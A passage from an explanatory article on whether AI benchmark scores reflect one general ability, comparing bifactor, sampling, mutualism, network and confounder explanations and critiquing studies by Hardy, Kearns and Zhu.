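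Treating factors as summaries avoids these demands. In the 1970s, Schönemann and Steiger developed a version of this approach, regression component analysis. The analyst picks any set of weights, adds up the weighted scores, and uses the sum to predict each test. Like a principal component, the sum has no arbitrary part. However, Steiger notes that the parts of the test scores it fails to predict cannot all be uncorrelated with each other, so the sum does not account for the correlations between tests as a common factor would.

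When the component is a summary, "this component is mathematical ability" is true if people have agreed to use "mathematical ability" for that weighted sum. The coding analyst and the vision analyst would then have no dispute, since each would have defined a different quantity. But under this definition, adding a benchmark would change what mathematical ability is instead of measuring it better, and an AI model that had memorised leaked answers would have more mathematical ability because its scores would be higher. Most people mean something else by the term, so "average score on these mathematics benchmarks" would be a more accurate name. A summary can still be very useful for prediction, whatever it is called.

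Haig, who writes on scientific method in psychology, proposed a third view in 2005, that exploratory factor analysis is a way to generate hypotheses. To explain a pattern of correlations, the analyst infers that there may be a common cause whose nature is still unknown. Other methods must then develop this hypothesis and test it against alternatives. Indeterminacy is less worrying on this view, because early evidence often fits several theories and the method that suggests a hypothesis is not expected to confirm it too.

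A factor name is therefore a conjecture. The claim "this component is mathematical ability" is acceptable only after it has passed tests whose results were not used to form it. The best evidence would be an independent measure of the ability, as burnt area is for the size of a fire. Nobody has such a measure for mathematical ability, so the evidence has to be less direct.

New problems are one source of evidence. If the factor is mathematical ability, mathematics problems written after the analysis, in an unfamiliar format, should load on it, and equally hard problems from other subjects should load on it less. Finding this pattern would help rule out that the factor is skill at a particular kind of exam.

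Training experiments can also test whether a factor represents a real ability. Suppose that a factor loads 0.7 on each of ten mathematics benchmarks and that the ability it represents causes the scores. Training that raises the ability by one standard deviation should raise all ten scores by 0.7 standard deviations. If training on algebra raises only the algebra scores, it may have failed to raise the general ability, so a single experiment would be weak evidence against that ability. But if researchers tried many kinds of mathematical training and each improved only the benchmarks closest to it, a single mathematical ability would be a poor explanation of the scores, even if one factor fitted the correlations perfectly.

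## Different explanations that fit the same correlations

A good fit is weak evidence for a single ability because models with quite different structures can be equivalent, meaning they imply the same distribution, or the same correlations, for the observed scores. Some equivalent models only arrange the factors differently. Others have no common ability and explain the positive manifold by overlapping skills, abilities that help each other grow, or developers who train for every benchmark at once.

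### Higher-order and bifactor models

In one description of the invented table, each benchmark loads 0.82 on the skill for its subject, and the mathematics and reading skills correlate at 0.47. This description does not explain why the skills correlate. In a higher-order model, they correlate because a general ability influences both skills, which in turn influence the benchmarks. This model reproduces the table exactly if each skill loads √0.47 ≈ 0.69 on the general ability.

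In a bifactor model, the kind Ilić and Gignac settled on, the general factor influences every benchmark directly. Each subject also has its own factor, and none of the factors correlate. This model fits the invented table too, with loadings of 0.57 on the general factor and 0.60 on the subject's factor. Squaring these gives 0.32 and 0.36, so two benchmarks correlate at 0.32 across subjects and 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68 within a subject.

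*The Development of Hierarchical Factor Solutions* (Schmid and Leiman, 1957) gave a procedure for turning correlated factors into uncorrelated ones that keep the hierarchy visible. In the example, the loading on the general factor is 0.82 × 0.69 = 0.57. General ability leaves 53% of the variance in each skill unexplained, so the loading on the subject's factor is 0.82 × √0.53 = 0.60.

The same four columns of scores have now produced three different sizes for a general factor.

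| Analysis | Share of total variance | What the general dimension includes |
|---|---|---|
| Bifactor model | 32% | What all four benchmarks share |
| Rotated general factor | 50% | Also half of the 36% that only benchmarks in one subject share |
| First principal component | 58% | Also a quarter of the 32% that is unique to each benchmark |

The gap depends on the number of subjects. With ten subjects, two benchmarks in each and the same correlations, the shares would be 32%, 36% and 37%. So a table with few subjects can make its largest dimension look more general than it is.

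Even the 32% figure assumes that general ability has equal loadings on the two skills. With only two skills, any two higher-order loadings whose product is 0.47 fit the correlations equally well. If the loadings were 0.94 for mathematics and 0.50 for reading, general ability would account for 60% of the variance in each mathematics benchmark and 17% in each reading benchmark, and an analyst might reasonably call it mathematical ability. Estimating the loadings without assuming they are equal takes at least three subjects.

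The bifactor general factor has a determinacy of 0.55, compared with 0.86 for the rotated one. Its minimum correlation is 0.10, so two valid versions of it could be almost uncorrelated. The subject factors are slightly less determinate, at 0.50, and their minimum correlation is zero.

Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999), in *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model*, worked out when the two structures are equivalent ("hierarchical" is their word for bifactor). Every higher-order model is equivalent to a bifactor model in which the ratio of the general loading to the subject loading is the same for every benchmark within a subject. In the invented table this ratio is 0.57/0.60 for all four benchmarks, so the two models are equivalent. A bifactor model without this constraint is equivalent only to a higher-order model in which general ability also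 affects some benchmarks directly.

The constraint can be tested if there are enough benchmarks. Suppose the benchmarks Maths 1, Maths 2 and Maths 3 have general loadings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 and subject loadings of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and a reading benchmark has a general loading of 0.6. Maths 1 and Maths 2 then correlate about equally with Maths 3 (0.58 and 0.60), but Maths 1 correlates more strongly with reading (0.48 against 0.30). An ordinary higher-order model cannot reproduce this pattern. In that model, a maths benchmark is related to the others only through the mathematics skill, so the one that correlates more with reading must also correlate more with Maths 3.

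### Six structures on one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six such structures on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 4,287 models submitted by 13 March 2025 and six benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, the hardest problems in MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. Unlike most of the studies described so far, it used data on whether each model answered each question correctly, about 88 million results in all.

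Fitting the models to every question at once was computationally infeasible, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to those questions, and repeated this 400 times. The table gives the median results for one of their two estimation methods. SRMR is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies, and by convention should be at most 0.08. The last column shows how well the factors separate right from wrong answers on held-out data, where 0.5 is chance.

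| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Higher-order | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

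Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model because it balances fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. They conclude that a strong general factor accounts for much of what the benchmarks share.

The case against uncorrelated benchmark factors, and against a single factor alone, is strong, but the choice among the remaining four structures is much less clear. No structure reaches the usual standards for CFI (0.95) or SRMR. Hardy and colleagues reply that the conventional cutoffs come from studies with 200 to 500 cases and fewer than 30 variables, and that with thousands of AI models RMSEA can be sensitive to trivial errors. But RMSEA is the one measure on which most of the structures do well. A typical error of 0.12 in a correlation isn't trivial, and it does not go away with a larger sample.

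The model with correlated benchmark factors fits best on every measure. Hardy and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what flexibility can achieve, partly because it predicts held-out answers so badly, with an AUC of 0.55. It is odd that the AUC is so low, because the higher-order model, which scores 0.89, is a special case of this model, with 6 loadings in place of 15 correlations. With thousands of AI models, nine extra parameters should not reduce the AUC that much. A problem in estimating or scoring the correlated factors seems at least as likely as overfitting. The AUC does not help distinguish the other structures either, since the model in which the benchmarks have nothing in common scores 0.90, almost the same as the bifactor model.

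Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" was a random mixture, then refitted the structures. The flexible ones still fitted well. Part of the bifactor model's advantage therefore comes from its extra loadings rather than from how the benchmarks divide up the questions.

The bifactor model beat the higher-order one in a likelihood-ratio test in every resample, which suggests that the constant ratio of loadings does not hold for these questions, though with this many AI models the test would detect even a slight departure. Hardy and colleagues point out that in human data bifactor models tend to overestimate the general factor and to absorb quirks that particular questions share. Nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models. Hardy and colleagues also write that model selection "is not ontology", meaning that the best-fitting structure need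 not be the real one.

Their reliability estimates agree with the earlier calculation that scores determine narrow factors poorly. On held-out data, the bifactor model's general factor had a reliability of 0.85. The factors for IFEval and MATH had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, and the other four were between 0.25 and 0.29. More questions per benchmark would raise these figures, but the current data give very little support for claims about what GPQA measures apart from general ability.

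### Many skills and no general ability

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the psychologist Godfrey Thomson saw as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor. He proposed that the mind has a great many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them, so two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

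Suppose there are N independent skills, each with a variance of 1, and that a test score is the sum of the skills the test uses. A test that uses a fraction a of them has a variance of aN, and one that uses a fraction b has a variance of bN. If the draws are random, the tests share abN skills on average, so their covariance is abN. Dividing by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

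abN/√(aN × bN) = √(ab)

This equals √a times √b, the correlation that a one-factor model implies for tests with loadings of √a and √b. If one test draws on 64% of the skills and another on 36%, they correlate at 0.48, as they would with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on a general ability. With a limited number of skills, the overlaps vary a little by chance. Shalizi's notebook page *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that the correlations can still come as close as one likes to those of a factor model, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

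This kind of explanation does not require random samples. The following 200 independent skills reproduce the invented table exactly.

| Benchmarks that use the skills | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| Both mathematics benchmarks and Reading 1 | 16 |
| Both mathematics benchmarks and Reading 2 | 16 |
| Both reading benchmarks and Maths 1 | 16 |
| Both reading benchmarks and Maths 2 | 16 |
| Only the two mathematics benchmarks | 36 |
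| Only the two reading benchmarks | 36 |
| One benchmark only | 16 for each, 64 in all |

Each benchmark uses 100 skills, so the correlation between two benchmarks is the number of skills they share divided by 100. The two mathematics benchmarks share 16 + 16 + 36 = 68 skills, and Maths 1 and Reading 1 share 16 + 16 = 32. Every factor analysis of the invented table gives the same results as before, including a general factor that accounts for 32%, 50% or 58% of the variance, even though no skill in the list contributes to all four benchmarks.

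Epoch AI's median correlation between recent AI benchmarks was 0.73, so under random sampling a typical benchmark would have to use nearly three-quarters of all the skills in which AI models differ. That may not be absurd, since benchmarks share many demands, but it makes the sampling explanation less natural than it is for human tests with correlations around 0.5.

*Measuring mental capacity* shows how to fit a modern version of Thomson's model to data, and describes it and Spearman's model as "statistically indistinguishable" but with radically different interpretations of how the brain works. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson disclaimed any commitment to it as an account of how the mind physically operates. Tredoux is right as far as the correlations go, but the models differ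 in how improvement affects scores. In Thomson's model, improving one skill raises scores only on the tests that use it, whereas in Spearman's model, an increase in general ability raises every score.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended a general factor, raised three objections to sampling. Sampling predicts that complex tests load most highly on the general factor, but some very narrow tests do too. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, although losing a random set of elements should weaken performance generally. Researchers can test the last point in AI models by switching off parts of a neural network and recording which benchmark scores fall. All three objections are to random sampling and are weaker against a version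 in which the overlaps have a pattern, like the one in the table. But that version is harder to refute because it can fit almost anything.

### Abilities that help each other grow

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, took a different idea from ecology. Suppose that ecologists measured many lakes and found that the good ones were better on every measure, from water quality to the variety of fish. They would not have to conclude that lakes have a general factor. The parts of a lake's ecosystem support one another, so a lake that does well in several respects will tend to improve in the rest.

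In their model, called mutualism, a person has W separate abilities that grow according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all abilities other than i. Here xᵢ is the present level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit that the person's resources, such as brain capacity, set on it. Mᵢⱼ is the amount by which ability j helps ability i. Without the second term, each ability would follow an S-shaped curve and level off at Kᵢ. The values of a and K differ between people, and those of M are the same for everyone.

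Growth stops when every ability satisfies xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, that is, when its level equals its own limit plus the help it receives. In matrix form, the final levels are

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the influences are positive, and small enough for growth to stop at all, the final levels cannot correlate negatively, even if the limits K are completely unrelated.

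For their main simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated people 16 abilities each, with independent limits averaging 3 and every Mᵢⱼ set to 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted with high loadings throughout. The formula shows why. With these settings, the final level of an ability is

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits)/1.05

so every ability contains the same sum. The correlation between any two works out at 1.04/2.04 = 0.51. By comparison, when the simulated people had one shared source of high or low limits and no mutual help, the correlations were also about 0.5 and the same one-factor model fitted. With equal influences, the mutualism model and a one-factor model with equal loadings are exactly equivalent.

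The sum of the limits is not a common factor in Spearman's sense. One person may have a high sum because of exceptionally high limits in memory, another because of high limits in language, and a third because none of their limits is low.

The positive manifold still appeared when van der Maas and colleagues drew the influences at random, so that they were unequal and about a fifth were negative. When abilities strengthened others in their own group more (0.08) than those in other groups (0.02), a model with four group factors and a general factor fitted the simulated scores well, although no factor had produced them. Mutualism can also produce the invented table's four correlations across subjects and two within them exactly, if the four limits are independent and the influence is 0.367 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.063 between benchmarks in different subjects.

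Other patterns of influence have no equivalent factor model. Van der Maas and colleagues mention abilities arranged in a circle, where each helps only its neighbours.

The idea has some direct support in people. For example, better short-term memory helps children develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. For AI models it is still a conjecture. A language model that reads well can presumably learn more mathematics from the same textbook, but the equation describes how children develop, and nobody has shown that training a neural network follows anything like it.

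### Networks and latent variables

Mutualism is a network account, in which the measured variables influence one another directly, with no factor behind them. Statisticians draw such networks from partial correlations. The partial correlation between two benchmarks is the correlation that remains after removing what the other benchmarks predict about both. In the invented table, it is 0.64 for two benchmarks in the same subject and 0.07 for two in different subjects, so the network would have two strong links and four weak ones and would reproduce the correlations perfectly.

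For right or wrong answers, the equivalence is a theorem. *Network Psychometrics* explains that a class of network models and a class of item response models give exactly the same probability distribution over the observed answers, and Kruis and Maris (2016) and Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues also published on the equivalence. The network is the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Write xᵢ = 1 if an AI model answers question i correctly and −1 if it does not. The probability of a whole set of answers is then proportional to

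exp(Σᵢ τᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

where τᵢ measures how easy question i is and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between questions i and j.

The simplest case takes three steps. Suppose each link is a product of two numbers that belong to the questions, ωᵢⱼ = αᵢαⱼ. Since xᵢ² is always 1, the sum over the links then equals half the square of s = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, minus a constant. Next, exp(s²/2) is the average of exp(sθ) when θ follows a standard normal distribution, so one can replace the links with an average over an unobserved variable θ. Finally, exp(sθ) splits into one term for each question, so once θ is given, the answers are independent of one another, and the probability of a correct answer to question i is

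1/(1 + exp(−2(τᵢ + αᵢθ)))

This is a standard item response model with a single ability θ, though the overall distribution of θ is not quite normal. It replaces the links with an ability but gives every possible set of answers the same probability as before. If the links do not have this product form, the equivalent item response model needs more than one ability.

Even question-by-question answers from an unlimited number of AI models therefore cannot distinguish a general network from a general latent variable model. Simple versions of the two do differ. Suppose five benchmarks form a chain in which only neighbours influence each other, and neighbours correlate at 0.80. All ten correlations are positive and average 0.66, the same average as for five benchmarks that each load 0.81 on one factor. But partial correlations between non-neighbours in the chain are zero, while all ten partial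 correlations under the single factor are 0.22. A one-factor model with positive loadings always gives partial correlations that are positive and smaller than the ordinary ones.

van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, propose a test that uses three predictions of this kind to compare sparse networks with one-factor models. They add that constraints that make sense in one framework often have no clear meaning in the other. A chain has a natural interpretation as a network but a clumsy one as a set of factors. The comparison needs care in practice, since Kan, De Jonge and colleagues, in *How to compare psychometric factor and network models*, conclude that standard software for structural equation models is not suitable for it.

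The network account is also open to an objection that does not depend on fit. In an ordinary benchmark run, an AI model answers each question separately and its parameters do not change in between, so getting one question right cannot help it with the next. Links between answers must come from training, where learning one skill may have helped with another.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, describes two ways in which a single dimension could dominate benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well an AI model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is increase it. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of them.

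He says benchmark scores look the same in both worlds, to a first approximation, and a simple statistical model shows why. In the deep world, an AI model's standardised score on a benchmark is 0.84 times its general ability, plus something specific to the benchmark. In the contingent world, it is 0.84 times the developer's overall effort (its money, staff and data), plus luck or emphasis specific to that benchmark. In both worlds, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7, and one factor with loadings of 0.84 fits perfectly. That factor is the AI model's general ability in the deep world and the developer's overall effort in the contingent world. Anything else that raises all the scores together, such as the AI model's size or release date, could also be the factor.

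The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models trained only to predict the next word in ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Burnham treats Claudiness as evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, though that training could still carry over well to other tasks.

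Which explanation is right affects forecasts. In a contingent world, Burnham writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", so capabilities will keep improving broadly only as long as developers can afford to pay. In a deep world, progress on the tasks developers train for would improve other abilities too.

Hardy and colleagues' data suggest that the answer may differ between abilities. They estimated how each factor in their bifactor model varies with an AI model's training method, accounting for its size and source. Instruction tuning was associated with a 1.82 increase in the factor specific to IFEval and a slight decrease of 0.22 in the general factor, so instruction following looks like something developers add separately. No training method was reliably related to the factor specific to BBH, and Hardy and colleagues conclude that improvements on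 BBH come from the general factor. They warn against reading these results as causal, because they come from comparing existing models.

They also report that instruction tuning was associated with a drop of 1.03 in the factor specific to MuSR, and suggest that tuning may reduce models' "soft reasoning". This estimate is much less stable than the one for IFEval, with a slope reliability of 0.47 compared with 0.99.

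Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no AI model has seen in training, and checking whether it correlates with general capability. It should in the deep world, but only weakly in the contingent world, because nobody has worked on that ability. He notes that outsiders cannot tell what counts as unusual because they do not know what is in the training data, and that benchmarks on which leading models do badly tend to get more attention, which biases the choice. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test with their three psychological tests, but the results from their small sample were mixed. The average of the three tests correlated strongly with the standard benchmarks, while the visual puzzles hardly correlated with them at all.

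### Data that can separate the explanations

An equivalence holds only for a particular kind of data, so it doesn't follow that scores can never show why AI models differ. Most of the equivalences above concern the correlations between scores that each AI model obtained once.

Answers to individual questions can distinguish a general ability from a sample of skills. Suppose there are 200 independent skills and each question requires two of them at random. Any two questions then have about a 2% chance of sharing a skill. The underlying performances correlate at 0.5 if the questions share a skill and don't correlate otherwise. The average correlation is 0.01, the same as if every question had a loading of 0.1 on one general ability. But under a general ability every pair would correlate at 0.01, whereas under sampling a few pairs would correlate strongly and the rest not at all. Hardy and colleagues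 found pairs of questions that remained related under all six structures, often across different benchmarks. This is evidence against one ability plus random error. Overlapping skills would produce such pairs, but so would a shared answer format, so someone would need to read the questions to find out what the pairs have in common.

Shalizi suggests a geometric test, though he is not certain that it would work. With three factors and ten benchmarks, the average scores that AI models would get over repeated runs must lie in a three-dimensional space. If there are more skills than benchmarks, as in Thomson's model, they can lie anywhere. One problem is that finding the averages spread over every dimension would not count against Spearman's model, because its specific factors, one for each benchmark, would also spread them that way.

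Data collected over time can distinguish mutualism from a fixed general ability. In the mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they grow, and a person's final level depends on K and M, not on their starting level. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a 1949 study by Nancy Bayley, in which test scores from the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at age 18, but scores from about age 11 had a high one. Developers could study AI models in a similar way by saving copies during training and testing each copy. Under mutualism, an AI model that is unusually good at reading halfway through training should afterwards improve more at mathematics than others with the same mathematics score. If one fixed ability determines both, reading should have no such effect once the analyst has allowed for that ability.

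The accounts differ most in their predictions about interventions. Suppose a developer trains an AI model until its Maths 1 score is one standard deviation higher. The table below gives the resulting change in the other scores under each account, assuming each reproduces the invented table.

| Account | What the training improves | Maths 2 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifactor or higher-order | General ability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
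| Bifactor or higher-order | The part of mathematics that isn't general | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The 200 skills | A skill that both mathematics benchmarks and Reading 1 use | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutualism | The limit on Maths 1, followed by further growth | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Contingent world | Maths 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the test for a single mathematical ability, one experiment rarely decides between the explanations, because the developer does not know which of these things the training improved. If, over many experiments, training on one subject regularly raised all the scores by similar amounts, including those on benchmarks the developer had never worked on, the contingent account would be hard to defend. Improving just one of the 200 skills could not do this, because no skill contributes to all four benchmarks. If gains regularly spread but were smaller on benchmarks less related to the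 training, and continued to spread as training went on, mutualism would be the better explanation.

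## Model size and release date as readings of the first factor

Developers publish release dates for almost all AI models and parameter counts for many. Scores tend to rise with both, so a first factor could be measuring either one. Kearns tested this for size, and Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* tested it for release date.

### How AI models get into the table

The way developers make AI models affects the correlations between benchmark scores. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants of a few base models. People make these variants by training a base model a little further, merging it with another, or storing its parameters at lower precision. Thousands of such entries carry much less information than thousands of independent models would, and the families with the most variants have the most influence on the factors.

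Parallel analysis doesn't account for this. Kearns's random tables had 4,395 unrelated rows. Tables with fewer rows would have allowed for the near-copies. They have larger eigenvalues, so he might have kept fewer than five factors.

Newer models are also better at most things. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A shared trend like this has less effect on benchmark correlations over short periods. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI notes that benchmarks might rank some models differently over so short a period.

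In the invented table, release date could account for everything that mathematics and reading share. Suppose each of the four benchmarks correlates at 0.57 with release date. Two benchmarks with nothing else in common would then correlate at 0.57² = 0.32, which is the table's correlation between mathematics and reading benchmarks. Removing the part of each score that date predicts would lower the correlation across subjects to zero and the correlation within a subject from 0.68 to 0.53. The first component's share of the variance would fall from 58% to 38%. The general factor of the bifactor model, which has a loading of 0.57 on every benchmark, could therefore be release date.

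Developers know which tests people will look at. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 40 or more benchmark results in some recent release reports and note that these results influence what developers choose to improve. The first factor may therefore partly measure developers' effort, as in Burnham's contingent world.

### Removing size from 19 puzzle tasks

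Kearns suspected that the general factors in earlier studies were stand-ins for size. He began by predicting each of his 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks from the number of parameters, n, with an S-shaped curve:

score = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the score an AI model would get by guessing, β is the log size at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α is the steepness of the curve. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. After Kearns subtracted the curve's predictions from the scores, the mean correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

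Kearns then fitted an ordinary five-factor model to the original scores. The first factor accounted for 72% of the communal variance (the sum of the communalities) and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Its factor scores rose with log size (R² = 0.474). He took this as a sign that the factor was a proxy for size, although log size explains less than half of the variance in its scores.

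His alternative, the structured capabilities model, keeps the equation x = Λf + e and adds one for the factors:

f = w log n + u

The list w holds one coefficient for each factor, and u is the part of each capability that size does not explain. Size can affect a score only through the capabilities. Kearns also applied the inverse of the S-shaped curve to the scores to make the relation linear. He fitted the model with and without size, and with and without this transformation.

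| Version | RMSEA | Shares of communal variance, largest factors | R² of those factors with log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, no size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Transformed scores, no size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Transformed scores, with size | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

Kearns writes that including model size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. But the factor had already split in the second version, which does not include size, so the transformation caused the split.

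Adding size made the fit slightly worse, but it improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria by about 3,300. These criteria measure how likely the data are under a model, with a penalty for extra parameters. For normally distributed variables, an improvement this large would be expected if the scores could predict log size with an R² of about 0.53. The improvement therefore confirms the undisputed relation between scores and size, but it does not show that the general factor is only size.

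In his second experiment, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated five capabilities from the other 18, once with his model and once with principal components, as Ruan and colleagues had done. He related the missing subtask to these capabilities using the 80% of AI models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with the capabilities from his model, 1.47 with the principal components and 3.56 with size alone.

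The advantage over principal components is weak evidence. Kearns's model won on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and if the two methods were equally likely to win each subtask, it would win at least that many about 18% of the time. One subtask, temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the gap in average error. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, from a test that appears to treat the two sets of errors as unrelated. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predicted the same subtasks, and on his published errors it gives a p-value of about 0.18.

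Kearns's model also differs from the other method in using factors instead of components, transformed scores instead of raw ones, and information about size. Even a clear win for it would therefore not have shown that size helped. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because it means that the other subtasks contain a lot of information that the parameter count lacks.

### Removing release date from a frontier leaderboard

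Developers of leading AI models mostly do not publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. The scores come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026, which listed 548 configurations, each being one AI model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, and the main results use the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Four of the twelve are what Zhu calls economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with tools. GDPval, for example, compares the quality of professional work products. To test whether these four measure something the academic benchmarks do not, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds beforehand. The file records show that the plan preceded the data by 59 minutes, though Zhu admits such records are weaker evidence than public registration.

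Zhu expected the first factor to account for more than half of the common variance. Zhu reports that the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of it, and that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. Scores on the first factor followed release date with an R² of 0.505, above the required 0.30.

Zhu's next hypothesis was that removing the date trend from every benchmark would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell 14.9 points to 59.6%, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. But the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with both no drop and a drop of 15 points. The threshold also has little meaning, because Zhu chose it believing that Kearns's correction for size had lowered the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%, and later acknowledged that this was a misreading.

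Another problem is that the share depends on the choice of axes. Zhu calculated it from the unrotated maximum likelihood solution, whose first axis need not point in the direction of greatest common variance. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 9.53, and the common variance is 10.45. If the three factors reproduce the correlations closely, an axis in the direction of greatest common variance would account for between 82% and 91% of it.

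Some of Zhu's robustness checks suggest that the first axis moves easily. Keeping one configuration per AI model leaves 89 of the 96 rows, but the first factor's share rises from 74.5% to 90.2% and the drop after adjustment grows to 24.1 points. Among the 58 models with known training computation, adjusting for date lowers the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and computation lowers it by only 9.3 points. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variance they share, but that would change their coefficients, not the residuals that go into the factor analysis. Comparing mean correlations before and after adjustment, as Kearns did, would not depend on the axes.

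### Confounder or cause

A confounder is a variable that makes two others correlate by influencing both. If model size is a confounder, it improves arithmetic and sarcasm detection separately, and no single ability connects the two. But size could instead produce a general ability that raises both scores. Adjusting for size lowers the correlation in both cases.

Kearns's figures fit the second case very well. Suppose that one real ability has a loading of 0.8 on every subtask, so that any two subtasks correlate at 0.64, and that size accounts for 47.4% of the variance in this ability, the R² Kearns found for his first factor. After adjusting for size, the correlation would be

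0.64 × (1 − 0.474)/(1 − 0.64 × 0.474) = 0.48

This example assumes that the ability is real, yet it produces the same fall in correlation that Kearns reports. The figures also fit a common influence that is not an ability, such as a developer's overall effort, if it is equally related to size. The fall in correlation therefore cannot show which interpretation is right.

Kearns's own model treats size as an upstream influence on capabilities. If that is correct, a capability should vary with size, so it is hard to treat the relation as a sign that a factor is illusory. Kearns also says that his model is observational and gives no basis for causal claims.

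Adjusting benchmark scores for release date is like comparing a child's test scores with those of children the same age, as psychologists usually do. Ten-year-olds do better than six-year-olds on nearly every mental test, so comparing children of the same age shows whether a child is ahead of their classmates but removes real growth. Adjusting for release date shows whether AI models that are ahead of their contemporaries on one benchmark are also ahead on others. A buyer choosing between current models would want to know that, and Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window for this purpose. A forecaster who wants to know how much more capable next year's models will be should not remove the trend, because they are trying to predict it.

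Neither model size nor release date can fully explain the correlations. If parameter count were all the subtasks had in common, adjusting for it would have reduced the correlations to about zero, not 0.48. Krakauer's correlations also remained after removing a trend in release date. But both variables are crude measures of how an AI model was made, so other shared influences could remain after both adjustments. For example, a small recent model may have had better training data than a large old one.

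Hardy and colleagues treat size as a driver of ability and find that its effect on the general factor is consistent across architectures, contributors and training methods. On a scale where 1 means that the effect is the same everywhere, the estimate is 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores. We would expect this result if size produced a general ability in much the same way in every family of models, but also if size improved many separate skills at similar rates.

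The causal reading seems more plausible for size, because a larger model must do better through something it has learned. Even if the first factor is only size, abilities are still needed to explain the scores, though there could be one ability or many that grow together. The case is less clear for release date, which stands in for everything that changes between generations, including better data, better training methods and more familiarity with the benchmarks. Adjusting for date removes all of these together.

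### Counting dimensions by prediction

Zhu's third hypothesis was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the date adjustment. It failed because parallel analysis kept only one factor. The fourth hypothesis was that several factors would predict the economic benchmarks better than a single index, and the results supported it.

To test it, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, once using their average and once using an AI model's scores on three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors without the AI models whose scores were being predicted, so those scores could not influence the factors. The predictions used ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients slightly to reduce the effect of noise.

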